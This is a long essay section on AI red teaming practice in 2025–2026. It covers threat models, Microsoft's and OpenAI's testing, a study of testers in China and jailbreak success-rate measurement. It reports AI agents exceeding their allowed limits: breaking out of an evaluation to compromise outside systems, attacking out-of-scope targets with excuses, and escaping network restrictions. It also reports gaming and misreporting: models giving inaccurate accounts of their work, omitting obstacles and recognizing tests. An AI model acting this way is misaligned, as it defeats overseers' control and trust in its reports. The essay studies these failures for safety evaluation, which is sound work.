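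AI companies now worry about many of the same kinds of content, and Gillespie and colleagues observe that these companies rarely explain how they decide what is harmful. Companies have strong commercial reasons to test for failures such as invented answers, which business customers do not want, but less reason to look for harm to people who are not their customers. In the bank example, an employee might consider a blunt answer about missed payments efficient, while a customer in serious debt might find it humiliating.

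Gillespie and colleagues also ask who does the work and on what terms. A company's own testers usually have secure jobs but may be unable to refuse a task or speak publicly about what they find. Some outside experts receive prestige or free use of a company's models instead of money. Companies are also moving some of the work to contractors, often overseas. When many workers in different countries each do a small part, it is harder to trace who did what and to protect the workers.

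Content moderators' distress went largely unnoticed for years, and Gillespie and colleagues want researchers to study psychological harm to red teamers so that it isn't overlooked in the same way. Their essay reports no new study, so it cannot show how common such harm is. Sinha and colleagues recommend limiting testers' exposure to disturbing content and offering them help to recover. Working conditions can also affect the results. For example, some of Anthropic's crowd workers, who were paid by the set, reused templates.

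In a report published by the research institute Data & Society, Singh and colleagues propose involving the public in red teaming, addressing inequalities of power and thinking critically about AI beyond technical stress tests. Public testers can bring knowledge that a company lacks, as Singapore's tests in regional languages showed. But inviting people to find flaws does not give them a say in what happens next. At DEF CON in 2023, the organizers chose the challenges, and the companies were free to ignore the results.

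Participation can also become exploitative. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking members of marginalized groups to explain their own marginalization can easily become a mere transaction. The bank could reduce this risk by paying customers who have been in debt to help decide, before the test, which answers about debt would be harmful, as well as to supply examples. It could also tell them afterwards what it had changed.

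### Harms without an attacker

Sinha and colleagues think AI red teaming has neglected the adversary, while Majumdar and colleagues think it has focused too narrowly on finding attacks. Their proposals still overlap a good deal. Both groups want testers to examine the whole system, use realistic scenarios and coordinate disclosure, and they want legal protection for outsiders who test in good faith. Majumdar and colleagues also urge AI red teams to learn from cybersecurity, although they admit that its methods may not transfer to systems whose behavior depends on chance and on the people around them.

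The two approaches also overlap in their use of systems theory, which studies how the parts of a system interact. Majumdar and colleagues recommend it for AI red teaming. The Software Engineering Institute's slide set *STPA-SEC for AI* (2026) applies it to the security of AI-enabled systems, alongside red teaming that imitates an attacker's thinking.

The two proposals differ more over harms that nobody intends. If the bank's chatbot gives vaguer answers about loans to people who write in imperfect English, a team has no attacker whose goals and methods it could copy. The same is true when a customer relies on a wrong deadline, when a cold reply distresses someone, or when answers slowly become less accurate. Misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions, is less clear. Sinha and colleagues point out that the software then becomes the adversary, somewhat like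 a disloyal employee, and testers could imitate that.

Sinha and colleagues address these harms by advising the team to consult specialists such as psychologists and sociologists if a test's goals include harm to people's well-being. But under their division of duties, the host sets the goals, so a bank worried only about fraud could leave such harms out. Their method of choosing targets also relies on the likelihood of exploitation, which is a poor guide to harms that occur without anyone exploiting the system.

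Accidents and attacks need different measurements. Suppose the chatbot has 100,000 conversations a month and gives a wrong deadline in 0.5 percent of them, or about 500. The bank can estimate that number from a representative sample of ordinary conversations. To look for bias, testers could ask the same question many times in standard and imperfect English and compare the answers. Neither method would reveal much about the fault in the staff summaries. That fault might harm nobody for a year and then expose thousands of customers in a week once a fraudster discovered it.

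CSET's account of threat models suggests a way to plan for both. CSET uses "threat model" more broadly than security specialists usually do, to describe a system, its weaknesses and the circumstances in which they might matter, including how people use it. In one of its examples, attackers hide instructions in an email to make a company's AI assistant send them private data. In another, an ordinary user relies on a chatbot's false legal advice and may face a fine in court. The bank's threat model could include a customer who asks about a disputed payment, receives the wrong deadline and loses the money. The defense would be to take the deadline from the bank's own records, and testers could check it by asking the questions that customers ask.

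## Practice in 2025 and 2026: scope, adversaries and decisions

### Microsoft's tests of 100 products

Some developers were already testing for accidents as well as attacks. In January 2025, Microsoft's AI red team described more than 80 operations on over 100 products in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. The team breaks each possible failure into five parts: the system, the actor, the actor's methods, the weakness that lets those methods work, and the impact. The actor may be a scammer or an ordinary user who means no harm. Where possible, the team matches the methods to entries in ATT&CK or in ATLAS, a similar MITRE catalogue for attacks on AI.

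Two of the paper's five case studies show how much this scheme covers.

| Part | Video-processing application | Image generator |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | An attacker | An average user |
| Method | Upload a malicious video file | Ask for a picture of, say, a secretary and a boss without giving their genders |
| Weakness | An outdated component | Bias in the model |
| Impact | Access to internal resources | Pictures that may reinforce stereotypes |

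The outdated component was FFmpeg, a common program for handling video. The flaw was outside the AI model, so testing the model alone would have missed it. The application's developers installed a secure version of FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

The testers sent each prompt to the image generator 50 times and manually recorded the gender of the people in the images. This case involved no attack, although Microsoft describes AI red teaming as the imitation of real-world attacks. The paper includes four sample images but no totals, so readers cannot tell how strong the bias was.

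The team plans a test by starting from the harm a failure could do and working back to the ways someone might cause it, much as Sandia's IDART began with "nightmare consequences". The team then rules out attacks that depend on abilities the model lacks. For example, a small model that cannot decode a message cannot follow instructions hidden in it. The team also considers the intended use, since a mistake in a summary of a patient's records does more damage than one in a short story.

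The team also found that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. Many researchers use a model's internal workings to calculate which inputs will succeed. This takes a lot of computing power and usually requires full access to the model, which most commercial products do not give. Microsoft's experience supports Sinha and colleagues' call for realistic threat models, because criminals may never use the method that performs best in a research paper.

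Microsoft's results across languages look more reassuring than Singapore's, but they cover only languages with far more written material online than Khmer. The team tested the Phi-3.5 language models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well from English to the other three, although Microsoft had done the later stages of training only in English. The team says that languages with less written material need further study.

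At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks, and the staff responsible for each product develop the remedies. Testers therefore don't have to judge their own repairs, but they can finish their work without the product changing. The paper describes the repair of the video application and repeated rounds of testing and repair for the Phi-3 models. It does not report how many flaws the team found in all, how many Microsoft fixed, or whether any delayed a product.

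The team does not expect to ever make AI systems completely secure. Like Cattell, it wants to raise the cost of attacks, ideally above what the attacker would gain. It concedes that jailbreaking most models was still cheap.

### OpenAI's outside testers

OpenAI has used outside experts for red teaming since it tested DALL·E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company organizes their work. Its staff usually choose the first subjects to test and recruit experts in them. The staff also decide which version of the model the testers will get, write the instructions, and turn the results into repeatable tests. Ideally, each subject comes with a hypothesis about what might go wrong, who would be harmed, and who or what (not necessarily an attacker) would cause it.

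Each version of a model has drawbacks for testing. An early version without safeguards may show what the model could do, but it is harder to use and may not reveal the model's full abilities. A later version lets testers attack some of the safeguards. Only the released product includes everything an attacker would face, such as monitoring, but by then the public is already using it.

While testing the speech feature of GPT-4o, red teamers found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI used their recordings to develop safeguards and an automatic check for any departure from the approved voice. For the image generator DALL·E 3, the company had GPT-4 generate many more prompts like those testers had written, and used another GPT-4 program to check that the system refused or reworded the forbidden ones.

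Feffer and colleagues asked how anyone would check that a repair worked. A repeatable test partly answers that question, and a company can rerun it on every new version at little cost. But the test covers only kinds of failure that someone has already found, so people are still needed to find new ones.

Ahmad and colleagues say that using outside experts reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest, but they acknowledge that early access to a model may give testers an unfair advantage in research or business. An expert who hopes for early access to the next model has a reason not to upset OpenAI. OpenAI's staff also decide which findings break its policies and whether to change those policies. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds and practices for accountability of discovered risks".

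AI red teaming now commonly uses experts. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts past exercises by who took part and lists many more with subject experts than with crowd workers. It also lists 17 exercises in which people wrote the prompts but only four in which they evaluated the answers.

### When managers do not want the findings

Microsoft and OpenAI were describing their own work. *Organization Matters* is based on interviews by researchers at Syracuse University with 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. The participants included company testers, contractors, engineers who tested alongside their main job, and university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience. The researchers found the first participants through professional and social networks, then asked them to suggest others. The study therefore gives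 a good idea of what can go wrong in a workplace, but not of how often it does.

Participants often described red teaming as a last check. Eleven said it began after the software was built, and four said it sometimes came just before release. Fixing a design flaw that late is costly and delays the product. A contractor recalled that on the fifth day of one test, his boss hinted that the testers should lose to the blue team to save everyone trouble afterwards. In war games before the Battle of Midway, Rear Admiral Ugaki also made the opposing side lose, by overruling his umpires.

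Another contractor had worked on a weather prediction system. His team found a way to pause the sensors that fed the AI data, and got it to generate reports of imaginary disasters. Managers at first thought the reports might help promote the product on social media, but later they were furious and ordered the team to stop attacking. According to the contractor, the flaw was in the system's basic design and the defenders could not fix it. The study includes only his account, but the case shows how a test can find a serious weakness without making the owner any safer.

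Other organizations tested only what a regulator might punish. One expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and internet-monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any. A chatbot could pass that test and still give dangerous advice that used none of the listed terms. A tester at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second-worst in its industry at complying with safety rules, because regulators would go after the worst.

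The testers also had little power. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. One participant said that managers had gradually given the work of reviewing AI-generated pornography to women, whom they considered less likely to quit.

Working closely with developers can also make testers' attacks less creative, according to a university researcher, because testers who know how a model was trained tend to look for the faults that the training suggests. Inside knowledge helped Sandia's team find flaws in a design, but it can lead testers to miss the same flaws the designers missed.

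Some findings did lead to action. When people testing a psychological therapy chatbot showed signs of distress, its developers contacted them and arranged for a counselor to follow up. This helped the testers directly, whether or not the company changed the software.

Most participants did not rely on automated tools, which some called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. But Microsoft's testers say their own tool, PyRIT, helped them add automation to what had been fully manual testing. They also had enough staff to build and adapt the tool, which a team of four interns would not have.

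### Comparing attack success rates

Managers who want red-team findings may ask whether a new model is safer than the old one or a competitor's. Testers often answer with attack success rates. CSET observes that these rates make comparison easy but hide differences between individual prompts, and that outsiders cannot check them without the underlying records.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many of these comparisons are unsound. All six authors work for Microsoft. For a comparison to be fair, they say, the rates must describe quantities worth comparing, and each rate must measure its quantity accurately. To meet the first condition, testers need a threat model that states which kinds of harmful request interest them, what counts as success, and what an attacker may do.

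The number of attempts often causes confusion. In jailbreak research, an attack success rate is usually the share of goals the attacker achieves, such as getting help with a phishing website, rather than the share of attempts that work. Researchers can therefore raise the rate by allowing more attempts at each goal.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a study by Huang and others, which reported that its own jailbreaking method succeeded on 89 percent of prompts and a rival method on 31 percent. Huang and others judged one answer per prompt for the rival method, but for their own they generated 392 answers per prompt and used a program to pick the most promising one for judging. With 392 attempts, even a prompt that works 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of working at least once. The two figures therefore cannot show which method is better.

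Chouldechova and colleagues also ran 160 prompts 50 times each on a version of Meta's Llama 2, without any jailbreak, and got at least one answer judged harmful for 83 percent of the prompts. In an earlier study by Chu and others, the best of 17 jailbreaking methods scored 88 percent on the same model, with about 50 attempts per prompt. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, researchers who propose a new jailbreaking method should first show that it works better than repeating the same prompt.

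Two models can also be equally likely to give a harmful answer on a single attempt but behave very differently under repeated attack. Suppose testers try 100 prompts on each of two models, and each model gives a harmful answer 20 percent of the time. Model A always fails on the same 20 prompts and never on the others, while model B has a one in five chance of failing on any prompt. With 50 attempts per prompt, testers would still get harmful answers to only 20 percent of the prompts from model A, but to almost all of them from model B. Model B is more vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying, but criminals who share working prompts online might prefer model A, because those prompts work every time.

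The choice of goals can also distort a rate, because a model can look unsafe for answering reasonable questions. Chu and others wrote their 160 prompts to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one only asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten prompts about political activities and found that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

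Judges make mistakes as well, and may make more of them with one model than with another. The rate that testers can expect to report is:

(share of harmful answers the judge catches × true rate) + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

Suppose two models both give harmful answers half the time. With the first model, the judge catches 90 percent of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 30 percent of the harmless ones, so the measured harmful rate is 60 percent. With the second, it catches 76 percent and wrongly flags 16 percent, so the measured rate is 46 percent. The judge is right 80 percent of the time with both models, yet the second looks much safer. Other researchers have reported a real case in which judges often mistook a safe type of answer from Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models.

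Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to report how accurate the judge is for each model and each jailbreaking method. They don't object to red teaming that produces no figures. A single harmful answer proves that the failure is possible, however the testers found it.

Attacks on AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, need a different measure of success because the harm comes from the agent's actions. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes the malicious task, and scores partial progress separately. If an agent attaches a customer's private file to an email but never sends it, the attack counts only toward the progress score. The paper also measures how well the agent does its ordinary work when it isn't under attack, so that a defense doesn't score well just by making the agent useless.

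Even a well-measured rate can provide too little evidence about the worst risks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far one test result should change someone's belief about a model. A clean result on a fairly small benchmark can be stronger evidence than a single failure when the harm is common, but no benchmark of practical size is large enough for this when the harm is rare. Kaur compared eight sets of tests with the required size and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

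Kaur extends the argument to testers who adapt their attacks. A test is informative to the extent that safe and unsafe models perform differently on it, and a high success rate alone does not guarantee a difference. Sandia's team, for example, found weaknesses in every system it examined, so finding them was little help in judging whether one system was safer than another.

### Testing what a model can do

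Success means something different in capability elicitation, which aims to find out what a model can do. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, for example, studies what the company's most advanced models could do in dangerous fields. Ahmad and colleagues include similar work in external red teaming. One question they suggest for cybersecurity experts is whether a model makes attacks faster, cheaper or less dependent on expertise.

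A red team usually attacks a system to test its defenses, as when a bank hires one. When a developer has its model attack a computer system, the developer is testing the model instead. A failed attack may be good news for the bank, but the developer may learn from it only that the testers did not get the best out of the model.

A recent example is OpenAI's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the company tested the model on flaws that had become public between June and August in Google's Chrome browser and its V8 engine, which runs the programs inside web pages. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of the attacker's choice in 53.5 percent of attempts, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The increase shows that the newer model is a more capable attacker, but not whether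 its safeguards are better or worse.

In a separate evaluation by the testing firm Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems. One flaw let a malicious app read private data on a popular phone operating system without permission. None of the models overcame a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges. The discoverers are reporting the flaws through responsible disclosure, so the test of OpenAI's model has also given other companies flaws to fix.

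OpenAI responded to the findings by tightening the default limits on how much its models help with risky cybersecurity requests. It acknowledged that this would hinder some legitimate research by people who look for flaws in order to fix them.

### Tests that went outside their scope

An AI agent used as the attacker can also break the rules of the test. Human red teamers agree to rules of engagement and can lose their jobs or be taken to court if they ignore them. An agent is constrained only by its instructions, its training and whatever barriers its developers build around it.

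In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation while trying to complete their assignment, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. They compromised outside accounts and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that more than 1,000 agents were involved.

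The evaluation was alarmingly informative about what the agents could do, but it lacked the target owner's permission, which is the most basic requirement of cyber red teaming. Even when Marcinko's Red Cell went too far with a security chief, the chief's employer had agreed to the exercise.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied a similar problem in a simulation. It gave the model cybersecurity tasks and watched for unauthorized supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. According to Eastern Eye, GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 completed none in a smaller set of tests.

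In some runs, the model attacked unlisted targets even though AISI had told it explicitly that anything not listed was out of scope. Its written reasoning sometimes included a statement that an action was out of scope, followed by an excuse, such as that the action was harmless. A written scope is usually enough for a professional human tester, but it was not enough for this model. AISI cautioned that it had run the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and that the model may have recognized the simulation. The tests cannot show how often a customer would see this behavior.

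In another escape, during training on September 20, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline got through a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In a bank test, the control team can halt the attack at any time, but that protects the bank only if someone acts quickly.

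OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and use of tools for its most powerful models. It resumed training after cutting the models off from the internet, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Removing internet access is stronger containment than telling a model not to use it, because it does not depend on the model following instructions. But some tests need realistic surroundings, and testers learn less about how an agent would behave in the outside world as they remove more of it.

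### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. According to Mint, a different model had reached ChatGPT on September 20.

In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued a task without asking the user for permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had improved in that it was less likely to stop before finishing a difficult task. According to Digital Trends, Jain told The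 Wall Street Journal that it is hard to make an agent persistent while keeping it within its limits.

The decision is evidence against the claim that developers test only for show. None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied had led a developer to withhold a model, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to release this one. But it also had reasons to be seen holding back, since it was facing questions about its agents' break-ins and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently joined calls for slower AI development. These motives don't invalidate the test results, but they make it harder to predict whether OpenAI would make the same decision under less scrutiny.

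Rai, Mint, Digital Trends and Eastern Eye describe the work as internal testing or safety tests. None calls it red teaming, though it might count under a broad definition such as the one in Biden's order. The reported problems concern how the model carried out tasks and described its work, and a tester could find them without playing an attacker. The tests are therefore weak evidence about the value of adversarial testing, but better evidence that a company can make a release depend on what its testers find.

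### Two system cards and five questions

OpenAI published one system card before the shelved model and another after it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated September 3, and the card for GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, followed in November.

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card had a section on red teaming, according to CSET, but none of the headings in the first nine sections of the GPT-6 Astra card uses the term. Those headings refer to jailbreak evaluations, prompt injection, alignment and "monitorability", which is how well OpenAI can detect what the model is doing. OpenAI may have changed the label more than the practice, since people who write jailbreaks are still playing an attacker.

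Both cards describe tests with more than one kind of adversary. In the September card, some tests involve people who try to defeat the model's safeguards, while others treat the model itself as the possible opponent, such as one that checks whether it will leave a tempting but forbidden target alone. The November card includes the tests in which the model attacks other people's software. A reader judging a model's safety has to consider each of these adversaries separately.

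The scope is wider than in most early chatbot tests. The September card covers the model's use of tools, its behavior in realistic work environments, and jailbreaks that develop over several exchanges. CSET had warned that testing tools with fixed lists of prompts could miss such gradual attacks.

What counts as success depends on the test. In the browser test, it meant running the attacker's code, which is as definite as capturing a flag in a bank test. It is harder to judge whether a model has described its work honestly, because someone must decide which omissions matter.

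Some results are also harder to trust because the model can recognize a test and, like a bank's defenders, may behave differently when it knows about one. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Partly for this reason, the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects evaluations to become more misleading over time.

In both cards, OpenAI reports outside evaluations as well as its own. The September card has sections on those by AISI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, and the November card includes Irregular's results. AISI belongs to a government, which gives it some protection from commercial pressure. But outside testers can only report what they find, and OpenAI decides whether to release the model.

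OpenAI acted on some of the findings in the November card. The new models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, so the company adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. According to thezvi, this solved only part of the problem. Infobae reports that OpenAI also built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them, before using GPT-6.2 Astra more widely inside the company.

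In September, OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it described its own work inaccurately. Yet according to the November card, both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit obstacles they had met from reports of their work. OpenAI released them anyway and said it was investigating the cause. The card compares them with GPT-6 Astra rather than the shelved model, so they may still have been much more honest than GPT-6.1 Astra. But in public comments in September, Jain gave no figure for the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed, so outsiders cannot use those comments to check by how much GPT-6.2 Astra exceeded it.
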